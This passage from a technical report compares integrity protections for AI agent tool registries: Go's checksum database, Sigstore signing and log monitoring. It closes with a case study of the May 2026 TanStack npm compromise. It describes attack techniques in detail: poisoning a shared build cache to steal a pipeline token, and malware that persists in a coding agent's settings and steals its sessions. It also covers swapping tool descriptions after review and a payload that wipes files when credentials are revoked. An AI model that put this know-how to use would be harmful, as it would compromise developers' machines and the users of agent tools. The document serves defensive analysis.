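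This protection is unusual. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 package managers against a simulated registry whose public servers an attacker controlled. Only Go and vcpkg, which handles C and C++ libraries, verified every package, and only Go checked signatures by default. In Go's case this means the log's signature, not an author's. The results for three programs that often install agent tools were weaker:

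| Package manager | Compares hashes | Checks signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Always | By default |
| npm | If the project has a lockfile | After configuration |
| uv | If the project has a lockfile | Missing or incomplete |
| pip | With a lockfile and extra steps | Missing or incomplete |

A lockfile does the same job as go.sum. A user who starts an MCP server with npx or uvx usually has no lockfile for it, so they have to trust the download as if it were the first.

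The default setting matters because few publishers adopt optional protections. Attestations, which are signed statements about how a package was built, can give a client more information than a hash can, but *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that only 2.0–6.6% of packages on four large registries, including npm and PyPI, had them.

### Changed code and new code

Suppose an attacker hijacks Alice's GitHub account and moves the 1.2.0 tag to malicious code. The log already has the hash of the original, so the go command rejects the replacement. It also rejects malicious code that an intruder at the mirror serves to a single victim.

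An intruder who also controlled the database would need to create a split view, showing the victim a false log and everyone else the real one. Cox and Valsorda made this hard to sustain. The go command keeps its last checkpoint even when the user clears its cache, so the intruder would have to show the false log to the victim every time, and only to the victim. One mistake would leave the victim's machine with two contradictory checkpoints, both signed by the database. Users can also reach the database through another organisation's proxy, and the intruder would then have to give that proxy the false log too.

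The 2019 design has no witnesses, however, and a new machine has no saved checkpoint. An agent that installs a tool in a fresh container each time never keeps the checkpoints that would expose a false log.

Like any log, the database also accepts new malicious versions, so anyone who can push a tag to Alice's repository can still publish 1.3.0. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a proposal for AI package registries, makes the same criticism. James (2026) reports in *Fake Go DNS scanner spread malware through over 200 GitHub repos* that an attacker had published about 700 malicious releases since January. The database could guarantee only that everyone who downloaded a given release got the same code.

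### Email alerts for module authors

Alice can find out about an unexpected 1.3.0 by monitoring the log. GopherWatch, a free service by the developer Mechiel Lukkien, does this for her. She can subscribe to one module or to everything under a domain or path, such as all modules under github.com/alice. Lukkien explains in *GopherWatch* that the service regularly fetches new log entries and emails subscribers about matches, typically within 30 minutes.

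The delay is short compared with the days or weeks that a theft can otherwise go unnoticed. A client with default settings can't accept 1.3.0 until the log has an entry for it, so the first victim's download also makes the release visible to monitors. But the email only helps if Alice subscribed beforehand and reads it, and she may never see it if the attacker has also taken over her email account. The service depends on a volunteer who asks for help on the project's page, though the code is open and a company could run its own copy.

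### Withdrawing a release that nobody can delete

Deleting the 1.3.0 tag from GitHub would not withdraw the release. Google's *Supply chain security for Go part 2* (2023) explains that the mirror keeps serving its copy of openly licensed code even if the author deletes the original. Google wanted to avoid a repeat of an npm incident in which removing one package caused so much disruption that npm restored it within hours.

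Go offers retraction instead. Once Alice has regained her account, she publishes version 1.3.1 with this line in go.mod, the file that describes her module:

```
retract v1.3.0 // published by an attacker, do not use
```

The go command then stops choosing 1.3.0 when someone asks for the latest version. If Alice has no clean release ready, she can use 1.3.1 to retract both 1.3.0 and itself, and new users get 1.2.0. But a project that already lists 1.3.0 still builds with it. Its developers see a warning if they run the commands that add modules or look for updates, but not during an ordinary build.

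Retraction was designed for mistakes and is weak against a determined attacker. The go command reads retractions from a module's highest version, so a thief who still has access can publish 1.3.2 without the retraction and cancel Alice's warning. A dishonest mirror could also leave 1.3.1 off its list of versions. Valsorda acknowledges that the database can't efficiently prove such a list is complete. TUF's expiry dates would limit how long the mirror could hide a new release, but Go's log entries don't expire.

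To get malware taken down, module authors therefore also need help from Google, which can remove the files from the mirror, though the hash stays in the log. The Go team can add a warning to its vulnerability database, but developers see it only if they run a tool that checks that database.

### The BoltDB lookalike

*Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) disclosed a case in which an attacker exploited the mirror's permanence. BoltDB is a popular database module at github.com/boltdb/bolt. The attacker created github.com/boltdb-go/bolt and published version 1.3.1 with a backdoor that let them run commands on the victim's machine. The mirror stored this version in November 2021. The attacker then moved the tag on GitHub to clean code, so anyone who inspected the repository found nothing wrong, while the go command kept downloading the backdoor.

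This lasted for more than three years. Snyk's *Go malicious package alert* states that the module was reported to GitHub and Google on 30 January 2025. The mirror was still serving the backdoor when Boychenko published on 4 February, and Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed every version of the module as malicious the next day. According to *Typosquat supply chain attack targets Go developers*, Google later said that it had removed the module from the mirror and that the module was also gone from GitHub.

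Alerts for the genuine BoltDB's name would not have helped, because the attacker used a different one. But after the attacker moved the tag, the log's hash for version 1.3.1 no longer matched the code on GitHub, and a developer who bypassed the mirror would have got an error. A program that regularly compared tags with the log could have flagged the module years earlier. It would also have flagged honest authors who moved a tag by accident, so someone would have had to check each case.

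Boychenko still considers permanence a net benefit for security, because an attacker who takes over a good module can't replace the releases people already use. That seems right, provided the registry can quickly stop serving a release known to be malicious. The log can keep the release's hash after the download is removed.

### A transparent directory in under 500 lines

Google built its database in 2019 with its own engineers and servers. A small registry can now get most of the same properties from free components. Valsorda demonstrated this in December 2025 by adding a log to his key directory, an ordinary web service that people search by email address. The addition took fewer than 500 lines of code.

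Tessera, a free library, stores the log as a folder of tiles that any web server can publish. When a user looks up a key, the server sends a small text file with the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the witnesses' countersignatures, which the client can verify without contacting the log again. These formats follow the specifications of C2SP, a project that maintains shared standards for cryptographic software, so the directory can use existing witnesses and monitoring tools. Collecting the countersignatures adds less than a second to a key change.

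Valsorda also had to plan for log entries being permanent. He replaced email addresses with a hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can verify, which prevents outsiders from extracting a list of users. He logged a hash of each key instead of the key itself, in case someone submitted an offensive message disguised as a key. The original keys go into an ordinary database that monitors can query. The operator must not lose them, because monitors couldn't tell a lost key from a malicious one that the operator was hiding.

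The line count leaves out the libraries and the work of running the service, but even much larger logs are cheap to run. *The Tuscolo Static CT log* (Valsorda, 2025) put the annual cost of a web certificate log on a single server at £7,760, including the hardware. *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reported that the software was using two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and about 260 gigabytes of disk. A tool registry would store far fewer entries.

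### Public witnesses in 2026

Finding independent witnesses used to be the hardest part. An earlier network used dedicated devices called ArmoredWitness, but a single team at Google was responsible for all of them, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network*. Several organisations now run witnesses, and the Witness Network maintains shared lists of logs for them to follow. A log's operator asks to add it to a list, and participating witnesses then pick it up automatically. *The Navigli Staging Witness*, from Valsorda's company Geomys, describes a witness that updates its lists every 15 minutes.

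The network works, but its main public witnesses were still test or staging systems in 2026. IPng Networks, a volunteer-run operator, had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and promised to support it until December 2029, but had no launch date for a production version. Google was also still preparing its production witness. Geomys monitors its staging witness but doesn't page anyone when it fails. A log that requires countersignatures can't publish new entries if too many of its witnesses are offline, so a registry that adopted the system today would risk delaying releases unless it paid for a guaranteed service or named enough witnesses to tolerate failures.

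A tool registry would also have to choose its witnesses carefully. Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys. But Geomys also runs the directory, so it could sign two conflicting histories itself, then get Google's signature on one and Mullvad's on the other, without either company seeing a contradiction. The Google witness Valsorda chose is also for development only, and Google warns people not to rely on it. These problems matter little in a demonstration, but a tool registry should not count its own witness towards the threshold.

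### Hashes for tools and their descriptions

For tools that run on the user's machine, a registry could copy Go's design almost unchanged. Each log entry would contain the tool's name, version and package hash. The agent application would refuse any package whose hash didn't match the logged one, and Alice could subscribe to alerts for her namespace.

The registry should also log a hash of each tool's description and input schema, because the model acts on these. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that a server can pass a security review and later replace its descriptions with malicious ones, and that current clients don't alert the user. The client could hash the descriptions whenever it connected to a server and compare the result with the log entry for the approved version. This would also work for remote servers, though it wouldn't cover their code or their responses.

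*ETDI* (2025) instead proposes that publishers sign each tool's definition and issue a new signed version after any change, which the client asks the user to approve. The signature ties the definition to its publisher, but anyone who steals the signing key can produce validly signed definitions, and the publisher has no public record where it could find them. With Go's approach, the registry would record the definitions it observed, so publishers wouldn't need keys. The log could also record signed definitions, combining the two approaches.

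Some practical problems remain. Software can write the same schema in several ways, such as with the fields in a different order, so everyone would have to agree on one form before hashing. Some remote servers show different tools to different users, so the registry would need a separate hash for each tool instead of one for the whole list. The log should contain only hashes, as in Valsorda's directory, because a permanent public copy of a malicious description could mislead any AI system that read it, including one a publisher uses to monitor the log.

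Go's default would be harder to reproduce for agent tools. The Go team controlled the go command and Google ran both the mirror and the database, so one new release of Go turned the check on for most developers. Many companies make agent applications, and each would have to add the check and refuse tools that failed it.

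## Sigstore: short-lived signing certificates and a public log of signatures

Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free public signing service, records both what each release contains and who released it, while Go's checksum database records only the contents. PyPI, the Mac package manager Homebrew and Java's main registry, Maven Central, all adopted Sigstore signatures between May 2024 and January 2025, according to Sigstore's blog. A publisher signs each release with a new key that is needed for only a few minutes, so publishers have almost no long-lived keys that could be stolen or need revoking.

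### One signature, step by step

Suppose Alice releases version 1.2 of her weather server from a pipeline on GitHub Actions. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the procedure:

1. The pipeline gets an OIDC token from GitHub, a short-lived signed statement that this job is running Alice's release workflow. Someone signing by hand would get a token by logging in to a service such as GitHub or Google.
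2. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate linking the key to Alice's workflow. It also enters the certificate in its own Certificate Transparency log.
4. The program signs the package and discards the private key.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second transparency log. Rekor returns a signed promise to include them, with the time.

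The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes, according to Improving, a software consultancy. Most clients check the signature long after that, so they depend on Rekor's clock. Say the certificate was valid from 14:00 to 14:10 and Rekor recorded the signature at 14:01. A client that installs the package three months later checks that:

- Fulcio issued the certificate, and Fulcio's log contains it
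- the certificate names the identity the client expects for this package
- the signature matches the package
- Rekor's time falls between 14:00 and 14:10
- Rekor's log contains the entry.

If a thief recovered the discarded key at 15:00, Rekor would give any new signature a time after 14:10, and clients would reject it.

Users can easily forget to check the signer's identity. Anyone with a Google or GitHub account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so a valid signature alone shows only that somebody signed the package. Sigstore announced in *Cosign 2.0 released* that Cosign, its command-line program, would no longer verify a signature unless the user named the expected signer and the login service that confirms their identity.

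### Where the risk moves

OpenAI had to replace signing keys that might have leaked from a build job and from code repositories. An attacker can't steal Alice's key because it no longer exists, so they have to take over something that can get a new certificate in her name, or tamper with Sigstore itself. The table follows Sigstore's analysis.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | Who can repair it |
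|---|---|---|
| Alice's account or pipeline | Sign anything that clients trust Alice to sign | Alice, with GitHub's help |
| GitHub's login service | Sign as any GitHub user or pipeline | GitHub |
| Fulcio | Issue a certificate for any identity | Holders of Sigstore's root keys |
| Rekor | Put false times on signatures, or deny that genuine ones exist | Holders of Sigstore's root keys, though the log's history may be hard to restore |
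| Three of Sigstore's five root keys | Replace Fulcio, Rekor and their logs with false ones | Nobody, unless Sigstore regains control of the root keys |

When Sigstore revokes a Fulcio or Rekor key through The Update Framework, it can state when the compromise happened, so clients still accept signatures made before then. macOS did not have this option for OpenAI's certificates.

For most publishers, the account and the pipeline are the most likely targets. PyPI's *Security Model* warns that short-lived credentials are no substitute for limiting who can trigger a release workflow. Publishers also need to revoke old credentials. In 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that they published two versions through the project's own workflow and two later ones with an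 upload token that the project had not revoked. The project's attestations let investigators audit the malicious activity, according to Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

### Rejecting an identity instead of a certificate

Sigstore's *Security Model* explains that Fulcio's design avoids the need to revoke certificates. By the time a publisher discovers that someone has used their account, the attacker's certificate has expired. But the malicious signature's log timestamp falls within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime, so clients will keep accepting the signature for years unless they are configured to reject it.

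Sigstore's *Don't Panic* works through such a case at a company that checks every container image before running it. The checking program has a list of developers whose signatures it accepts. The company removes the hijacked account from the list, replaces the images already running, and searches Rekor for everything the account signed. Once the developer recovers the account, the company can put it back on the list, because the attacker has no key left to use. The company can also block a single image by its hash.

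Removing an identity from the list also blocks every genuine release that only that identity had signed. Rekor's timestamps would allow a narrower rule. Suppose an attacker controlled Alice's GitHub account from 10 to 14 March. A policy could read:

```
package:  io.github.alice/weather-server
accept:   signatures from Alice's repository, workflow release.yml
reject:   signatures logged from 10 March 09:00 to 14 March 17:00
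reject:   release 1.2.4, whatever its log time
```

The last line covers a release that Alice signed herself on 16 March, before she noticed that the attacker had left a backdoor in her source code. The period has an end because Alice can safely use the same identity again once she has secured the account. The start of the period is as hard to choose as the cut-off date for a stolen key. She would also have to re-sign any genuine release from those four days.

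Someone then has to deliver the policy to clients. At the company, one team runs the checking program, and *Don't Panic* concedes that the company can therefore ignore several problems that browsers had with revocation, such as long lists and offline clients. Those problems matter again when thousands of strangers install a tool. Sigstore doesn't solve them, because it leaves revocation to whoever writes the verifier's policy.

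The tool registry is the natural candidate to distribute the policy, because it already records which publisher owns which name. It could put the policy in the signed files of The Update Framework, whose expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide a change. Sigstore's threat analysis points to TAP-18, a proposal to let those files list a Sigstore identity instead of a publisher's key. Makers of agent applications could also send out their own lists, as browser makers do, and a company could enforce one in its private sub-registry. Without any of these, every user would have to hear about the theft and change a setting by hand.

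### Attestations on npm and PyPI

The two registries that supply most local MCP servers have made attestations almost effortless. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says that npm creates them automatically for releases that use trusted publishing. On PyPI, the official publishing action for GitHub has done so by default since version 1.11.0, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024). How common they are depends on what one counts:

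| Group | Share with attestations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry | *Reproducibility is Not Enough* |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% | PyPI (2025) |

The first row includes many unmaintained packages. Santos-Grueiro sampled only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, which better reflects what active publishers do. PyPI reports that more than 50,000 of its projects use trusted publishing.

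Ryan's tests of package managers showed that few installers check any of this by default. In November 2025, pnpm, another client for the npm registry, introduced an optional check that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. If all of Alice's releases have come from her pipeline with an attestation, the check will refuse a version that a thief uploads with a stolen token and no attestation.

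Santos-Grueiro replayed the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17 of them, including both infected versions of Axios from March 2026, one of which ran in OpenAI's signing job. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never published attestations, so the rule had nothing to compare them with. The rule also can't flag a release that comes through the project's own pipeline, and attackers had published 119 malicious npm versions that way.

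The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the check with the access they already had. pnpm checks that an attestation exists but doesn't check whose it is, so for 13 of them an attestation from the attacker's own repository would have been enough. Comparing signers' identities between releases would close that gap but can cause many false alarms. Alerting on any change in the signer's full identity would have produced alerts for 75.8% of npm and PyPI packages with at least two signed releases, largely because the certificate includes the name of a Git branch or tag. Leaving out the branch or tag name reduced the figure to 13.9%. A registry could record which repository and workflow each publisher has authorised, so that clients don't have to guess.

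Even pnpm's simpler rule blocks legitimate software. It blocked installation of the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those failures came from a single release, a 2023 security fix for an old version of the widely used semver library, which a maintainer had published by hand. A strict one-day waiting period before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases without checking any signatures. A tool registry whose publishers rarely sign would probably gain more at first from a waiting period, although it also delays urgent fixes and works only if someone else finds the malware before the wait ends.

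Designs for AI agents have begun to include Sigstore. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) recommends Sigstore signatures but leaves them optional. *ADR-012* (2026) proposes that a program called Assay check the signature on each tool definition against Rekor, though only in its enterprise edition. The proposal's sample code omits the prefix byte that distinguishes leaves from interior nodes in a Merkle tree, so it would reject genuine proofs from Rekor. Developers are safer using Sigstore's own libraries than writing this check themselves.

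### Watching for your own name

In its analysis, Sigstore asks all signers to watch the logs for unauthorised use of their identity, and it provides a free program, rekor-monitor, to help them do so. According to Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*, the program compares Rekor's current checkpoint with the one it saved on its last run and verifies that the log has only grown. It then reads the new entries and reports any that match the identities or key fingerprints on the owner's list. Since November 2024 it has been able to do the same for Fulcio's certificate log. Alice can run it hourly on GitHub Actions, and it alerts her by GitHub issue or email. According to Sigstore's *rekor-monitor* (2024), it starts from the latest checkpoint, so she has to search separately for anything an attacker signed before she set it up.

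In 2025 Trail of Bits prepared the program for production use, with funding from the Open Source Security Foundation. Its engineers added support for a new version of Rekor and made the program fetch the log's public keys through The Update Framework. They also made it validate certificates against trusted authorities, so owners can filter entries better. Finally, they fixed reliability problems and finished the ready-made GitHub job.

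If the monitor runs on Alice's GitHub account, an attacker who hijacks that account could switch off the job or close the issue. She would do better to run it from a separate account and send the alerts to an address that her GitHub login does not protect. She also has to compare each alert with the releases she meant to make, because if an attacker publishes through her pipeline, the entry shows the usual identity and only its timing or content looks wrong.

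### Two versions of Rekor

Monitoring also depends on how quickly a program can read the log. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says the company's AICR project had trouble with the original version, Rekor v1. Rekor v1's search index could find entries by email address or public key, but AICR signs from a pipeline that has no email address and uses a new key each time. AICR would have had to read all Sigstore users' entries, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew.

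Rekor v2, released in October 2025, stores its entries in tiles, as newer certificate logs do. NVIDIA found that it could read them about a hundred times faster, enough for a single program to keep up with the log. Each year's entries go into a new log, which limits how much a monitor has to read. But v2 has no search index. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* promised a separate search service with a verifiable index, which could prove that its results were complete. Until that service exists, someone who wants to look up a single identity has to read the tiles or rely on another organisation's copy. Sigstore also planned to add countersignatures from witnesses.

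Sigstore planned to make v2 the default but changed its mind because v2 requires changes to client software, and the coming switch to quantum-resistant encryption will require more. Sigstore announced in *Rekor evolution* that the public service would keep v1 as its default "for the foreseeable future", with v2 available to projects that choose it. Developers had already put v1 into maintenance mode, according to Sigstore's code documentation. Most publishers therefore still record their signatures in v1, which is harder to monitor.

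A project that moves to Rekor v2 still can't safely ignore v1. AICR's verification program accepts signatures from both versions, partly because its older releases are in v1. Someone who hijacked AICR's release identity could log a malicious signature in v1, where a monitor that reads only v2 would miss it. Watching Fulcio's certificate log would cover both versions, since the attacker needs a certificate to use either. Alternatively, the verification program could reject v1 entries dated after the project's move.

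### Does anyone monitor?

Go developers can subscribe to GopherWatch by filling in a form, and Trail of Bits named a similar hosted service for Rekor as a possible next step. No such service appears to have opened since. Sigstore's official documentation, *Rekor*, still directs publishers to the monitor they run themselves. Google has put a searchable copy of Rekor in BigQuery, its cloud database. Blauzvern and Martin-Jones (2025) present the copy as a resource for researchers in *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* and tell publishers to use a monitor. The copy is useful for investigating a known theft, but it doesn't send alerts.

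There is little evidence about how many projects monitor their identities. *Rekor v2 Signing* describes one project that did the work to make such monitoring possible. Researchers can't use Rekor to count the projects that monitor, because reading the public log doesn't add an entry to it. They could get a minimum by counting the public GitHub repositories that run the ready-made monitoring job.

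This matters more for Sigstore than for Certificate Transparency, where large companies and commercial services search the logs on behalf of site owners. If Alice doesn't look for signatures in her name, probably nobody else will.

### Email addresses in a permanent log

When someone signs by logging in, Fulcio puts their email address in the certificate, which is then stored permanently in a public log. Sigstore acknowledges in a blog post on privacy that this can expose an address the person had hidden on GitHub, and that anyone can look up everything the address has signed. A developer may be comfortable with this today but regret it in a few years, for example if their political situation changes.

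Signing from a pipeline avoids most of the problem, because the certificate then names a repository and a workflow. Most publishers on npm and PyPI sign this way, though a repository's name often includes its owner's username. The blog post offers several alternatives for people who sign by hand:

- They can sign with an ordinary long-lived key and still log the signatures. But then they have a key to protect and replace.
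- They can open an account under a pseudonym, which may break the login service's rules and doesn't hide them from that service.
- Their organisation can run a private copy of Sigstore, which takes a lot of work and gets less attention from outside monitors.

Sigstore could also record an opaque identifier in place of the signer's email address. A login service can give each website a different identifier for the same user, but few did so when the post appeared in 2022, and some changed the identifiers every few months. A proxy could instead replace each address with a hash, computed with a secret value so that outsiders couldn't guess the address. The hash would stay the same over time, so clients could recognise the same signer from one release to the next without learning who it was. This approach resembles Valsorda's solution for his key directory.

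The operator can also remove an address that is already in the log, even though the log is append-only. To check a root hash, a reader needs the hash of each entry but not the entry itself. If the operator withheld entry d2 from the tree of eight but kept publishing its leaf hash, L2, every proof for the other seven would still work. An attacker could misuse removal to hide a malicious signature, so the post suggests a waiting period before any removal and monitors that check whether the identity's owner requested it.

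## The TanStack hijack of May 2026: malicious releases that were signed and logged

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attack led to OpenAI's second certificate replacement. The project's own build pipeline produced the releases with genuine Sigstore attestations, which anyone could look up in a public log. However, the people who raised the alarm had been examining the packages rather than the log.

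### From a stranger's code to a signed release

Tanner Linsley of TanStack published an account of the attack the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. That morning, an outsider had proposed a change to the project's code on GitHub, and an automated job that measures the software's size ran the proposed code. The job shared a cache, a store of previously downloaded files, with the pipeline that makes releases. At 11:29 UTC, the job saved files to the cache that the attacker's code had altered. Two minutes later, the attacker closed the proposal.

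Nearly eight hours after that, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which automatically started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code, which took the job's OIDC token and used it to publish malicious versions at 19:20. Another merge had started a second run, which published more at 19:26, making two malicious versions of each package. The project's tests failed in both runs, so the pipeline skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's code published without it.

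The attackers never had a TanStack password or a long-lived key. Developers worry that one compromised workflow can publish every package tied to its repository (InfoQ, 2026). According to Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*, the attack affected only the repository for TanStack's Router and Start libraries. TanStack's other libraries were in separate repositories and were unaffected.

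### What the attestations had promised

Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) called this the first npm worm with valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how well build systems protect software from tampering. Some commentators concluded that users could no longer infer anything about a package's safety from its provenance, the signed record of where it came from.

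The standard's maintainers disputed the grade (SLSA, 2026). They agreed that the attestations were cryptographically valid, but pointed out that npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another build uses and no build can reach the platform's signing credentials. TanStack's pipeline lacked both protections, and a platform with them would have blocked this attack.

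This reply is correct and useful to a publisher choosing a build system, but less useful to someone installing a package. The attestations named the right repository, workflow and branch, so a client that checked all three would have accepted every malicious version, as SLSA acknowledges. Snyk's advice to restrict trusted publishing to one workflow and one branch would not have stopped the attack either, because the stolen token came from the release workflow on the main branch.

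GitHub has since made this route harder to exploit. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted jobs from changing the caches they share with other workflows. It also changed a widely used component to stop fetching strangers' code by default in the most commonly exploited types of job.

### Spread to AI companies and agent settings

The malware collected credentials from every machine that installed it. If the victim maintained other npm packages, the malware published infected versions of those too. Within hours it had reached packages from Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath. By the end of the day, Snyk had recorded at least 170 affected packages, including cmux-agent-mcp and nextmove-mcp, which appear from their names to be MCP servers.

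The attackers made a mistake that limited the damage. The security firm Wiz found that the credential-stealing code did not work in the Mistral AI and UiPath versions because the malware reassembled itself incorrectly, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center.

It is also unclear whether the attestations on these later packages were valid. Snyk reports that the worm forged attestations for every package it republished. Patch Day Alert cautions that these may only have imitated the format and might not have passed a check against Sigstore's log. If so, a client that verified attestations properly would have rejected them, but the package owners' log monitors would have had no entry to report.

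On developers' machines, the malware copied itself into the project settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it ran again whenever the agent used a tool. It added a similar trigger to Visual Studio Code. Security Boulevard (2026) notes that uninstalling the infected package leaves these copies in place. Even if a registry deleted a malicious release everywhere, the victim's agent would therefore still run the malware. According to Snyk, the malware also took saved Claude Code sessions, which can contain passwords and keys that came up while the agent was working.

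### Twenty minutes to a public warning

The first public warning came from outside the project, when a researcher from the security firm StepSecurity reported the compromised releases in a GitHub discussion that traeai's *TanStack NPM Packages Compromised* reproduces. A second researcher, who posts as carlini, confirmed the finding and had told npm a few minutes earlier. The incident report *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)* puts the public warning at 19:46, 26 minutes after the first batch of releases and 20 minutes after the second.

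Automated scanners were faster, and Snyk reports that they had flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication. *TanStack and the provenance gap* credits the security firm Socket with this, but Socket phoned Linsley only after the team had started its response. Linsley listed TanStack's lack of its own alerts first among the technical failings and wrote that the team needed "monitoring on our own publishes".

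### What a log monitor would have reported

TanStack could have used rekor-monitor to watch the log for entries under its own identity. In December 2024 Sigstore advised running the program every hour. An hourly check finds a new entry after half an hour on average, so it would probably have been no faster than the researchers. A monitor that read the log continuously could have sent an alert at about 19:21, five minutes before the second batch.

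That alert would have looked the same as an alert for any genuine release. A maintainer who had just merged a fix would have expected new versions and might well have ignored the alert. The monitor would also have needed a list of the releases the team intended to make, kept where the release pipeline can't change it. Otherwise, code running in the pipeline could add its own versions to the list. Projects that release automatically after every merge, as TanStack did, may have nobody who draws up such a list.

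SLSA suggests a simpler check, which is to raise an alert on any release from a failed workflow run. Both malicious batches came from failed runs, so an alert would have caught them within minutes. Linsley admits that this was luck. The attackers' code broke the tests, and more careful attackers could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The table compares four checks against the actual attack and two quieter ones that the same access could have allowed:

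| Check | Unplanned versions from a failed run (the actual attack) | Unplanned versions from a successful run | Malware added to a planned version during the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signature has the expected identity | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The workflow run succeeded | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The team intended this version | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
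| An independent rebuild gives the same package | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |

The last check is to rebuild the package from the same source code on separate machines and compare the result. This works only if the project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical package, and it can't detect malware in the source code itself.

npm now offers a version of the third check that works before publication instead of after it. With staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub, which owns npm, has made this optional. It would probably have stopped the TanStack releases, since a stolen pipeline token would no longer be enough to publish. But a maintainer could still approve a planned version without realising that someone had tampered with the build.

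### Deprecation, clean-up and removal

TanStack's maintainers could not delete most of the malicious versions themselves. npm does not let publishers remove a package that other packages depend on, because removal could break those packages. The maintainers could only deprecate the versions, which adds a warning but still lets people install them, and ask npm's staff to remove the files.

The sequence below combines Linsley's account with the times in *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)*. The removal times come from *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* by GDS K S.

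| Time (UTC) | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| About 20:10 | A maintainer removed the rest of the team's permission to change code | Limited the harm if a maintainer's computer was infected |
| 20:19–21:03 | TanStack deprecated the 84 versions | Warned users, but they could still install them |
| About 20:30 | TanStack asked npm to remove the files | None until npm acted |
| 21:30 | TanStack cleared its caches and merged a fix to the workflow | Closed the attackers' route into the pipeline |
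| 22:13–23:55 | npm removed the files | Stopped new downloads from npm |
| 15 May | TanStack declared its current releases safe | Users could update again |

The team made at least one mistake in the rush. A user in the GitHub discussion pointed out that the team had deprecated every version of one package, not only the two malicious ones, and a maintainer promised to restore the good versions. A prepared list of intended releases would have helped here too, because the team could have used it to tell good versions from bad.

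For about two hours after the second batch, until the team cleared the caches, another merge could have loaded the same altered files and published a third batch. Carlini warned at the time that replacing npm tokens alone would probably not prevent this, because the attackers had published through the trusted pipeline. For a hijacked pipeline, the equivalent of revoking a key is to withdraw its permission to publish until someone has cleaned it.

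TanStack later removed the type of automated job the attackers had exploited, switched off its build caches and pinned the components its workflows use to exact versions, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. It also stopped accepting login codes sent by text message.

### Malware that reacts to revocation

OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official security advisory, recommended that people who had installed a malicious version immediately replace every credential on the affected machine. But carlini had found that the malware installed a background program that tried the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token because the owner had revoked it, the program would delete the user's home folder.

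Victims therefore had to disarm the malware before revoking anything. Snyk gives this order:

1. Stop the background program and delete it.
2. Remove the copies in the Claude Code and Visual Studio Code settings.
3. Replace the credentials, starting with those that can publish packages.

A checklist in the article by GDS K S was confusing because it told readers who found traces of the malware to replace their credentials first, then warned a few lines later that doing so could delete their files.

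Delay is also risky, since the thief can use the credentials until the victim revokes them. On a single laptop the first two steps may take only a few minutes, and the victim can then revoke the credentials from a clean machine. The choice is harder for a registry or a company that wants to cut off hundreds of accounts at once. In June 2026 GitHub added a tool that lets companies revoke all of a user's credentials immediately. Using it would set off this kind of malware on any machine where the malware is still running.

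Suspending permissions may be a safer first step. The background program checked only whether GitHub still recognised the token. A registry that blocked an account from publishing but left its tokens valid could stop the worm from spreading through that account without triggering the deletion. The thief could still read private data with the token, so suspension can only allow more time for the clean-up. Future malware could also test for a loss of permissions, in which case only a backup would protect the victim's files.

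Companies can also easily overlook a credential that needs replacing. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the malware ran on the company's build machines at 19:21, about a minute after the first malicious release. The company believed it had replaced every exposed credential but had missed one. An attacker used it on 14 May to copy the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company found out on 16 May, more than four days after npm had removed the last malicious TanStack file.

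### The exposure window in minutes

The exposure window has three parts:

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time to reach clients

The calculation below uses the release, warning and removal times above, and treats the request to npm as the end of the decision. One of the affected packages, @tanstack/react-router, has about 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk. That averages about 1,260 a minute.

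| Part of the window | Period (UTC) | Minutes | Downloads at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 19:20–19:46 | 26 | 32,760 |
| Decide | 19:46–20:30 | 44 | 55,440 |
| Reach clients | 20:30–23:55 | 205 | 258,300 |
| Total | 19:20–23:55 | 275 | 346,500 |

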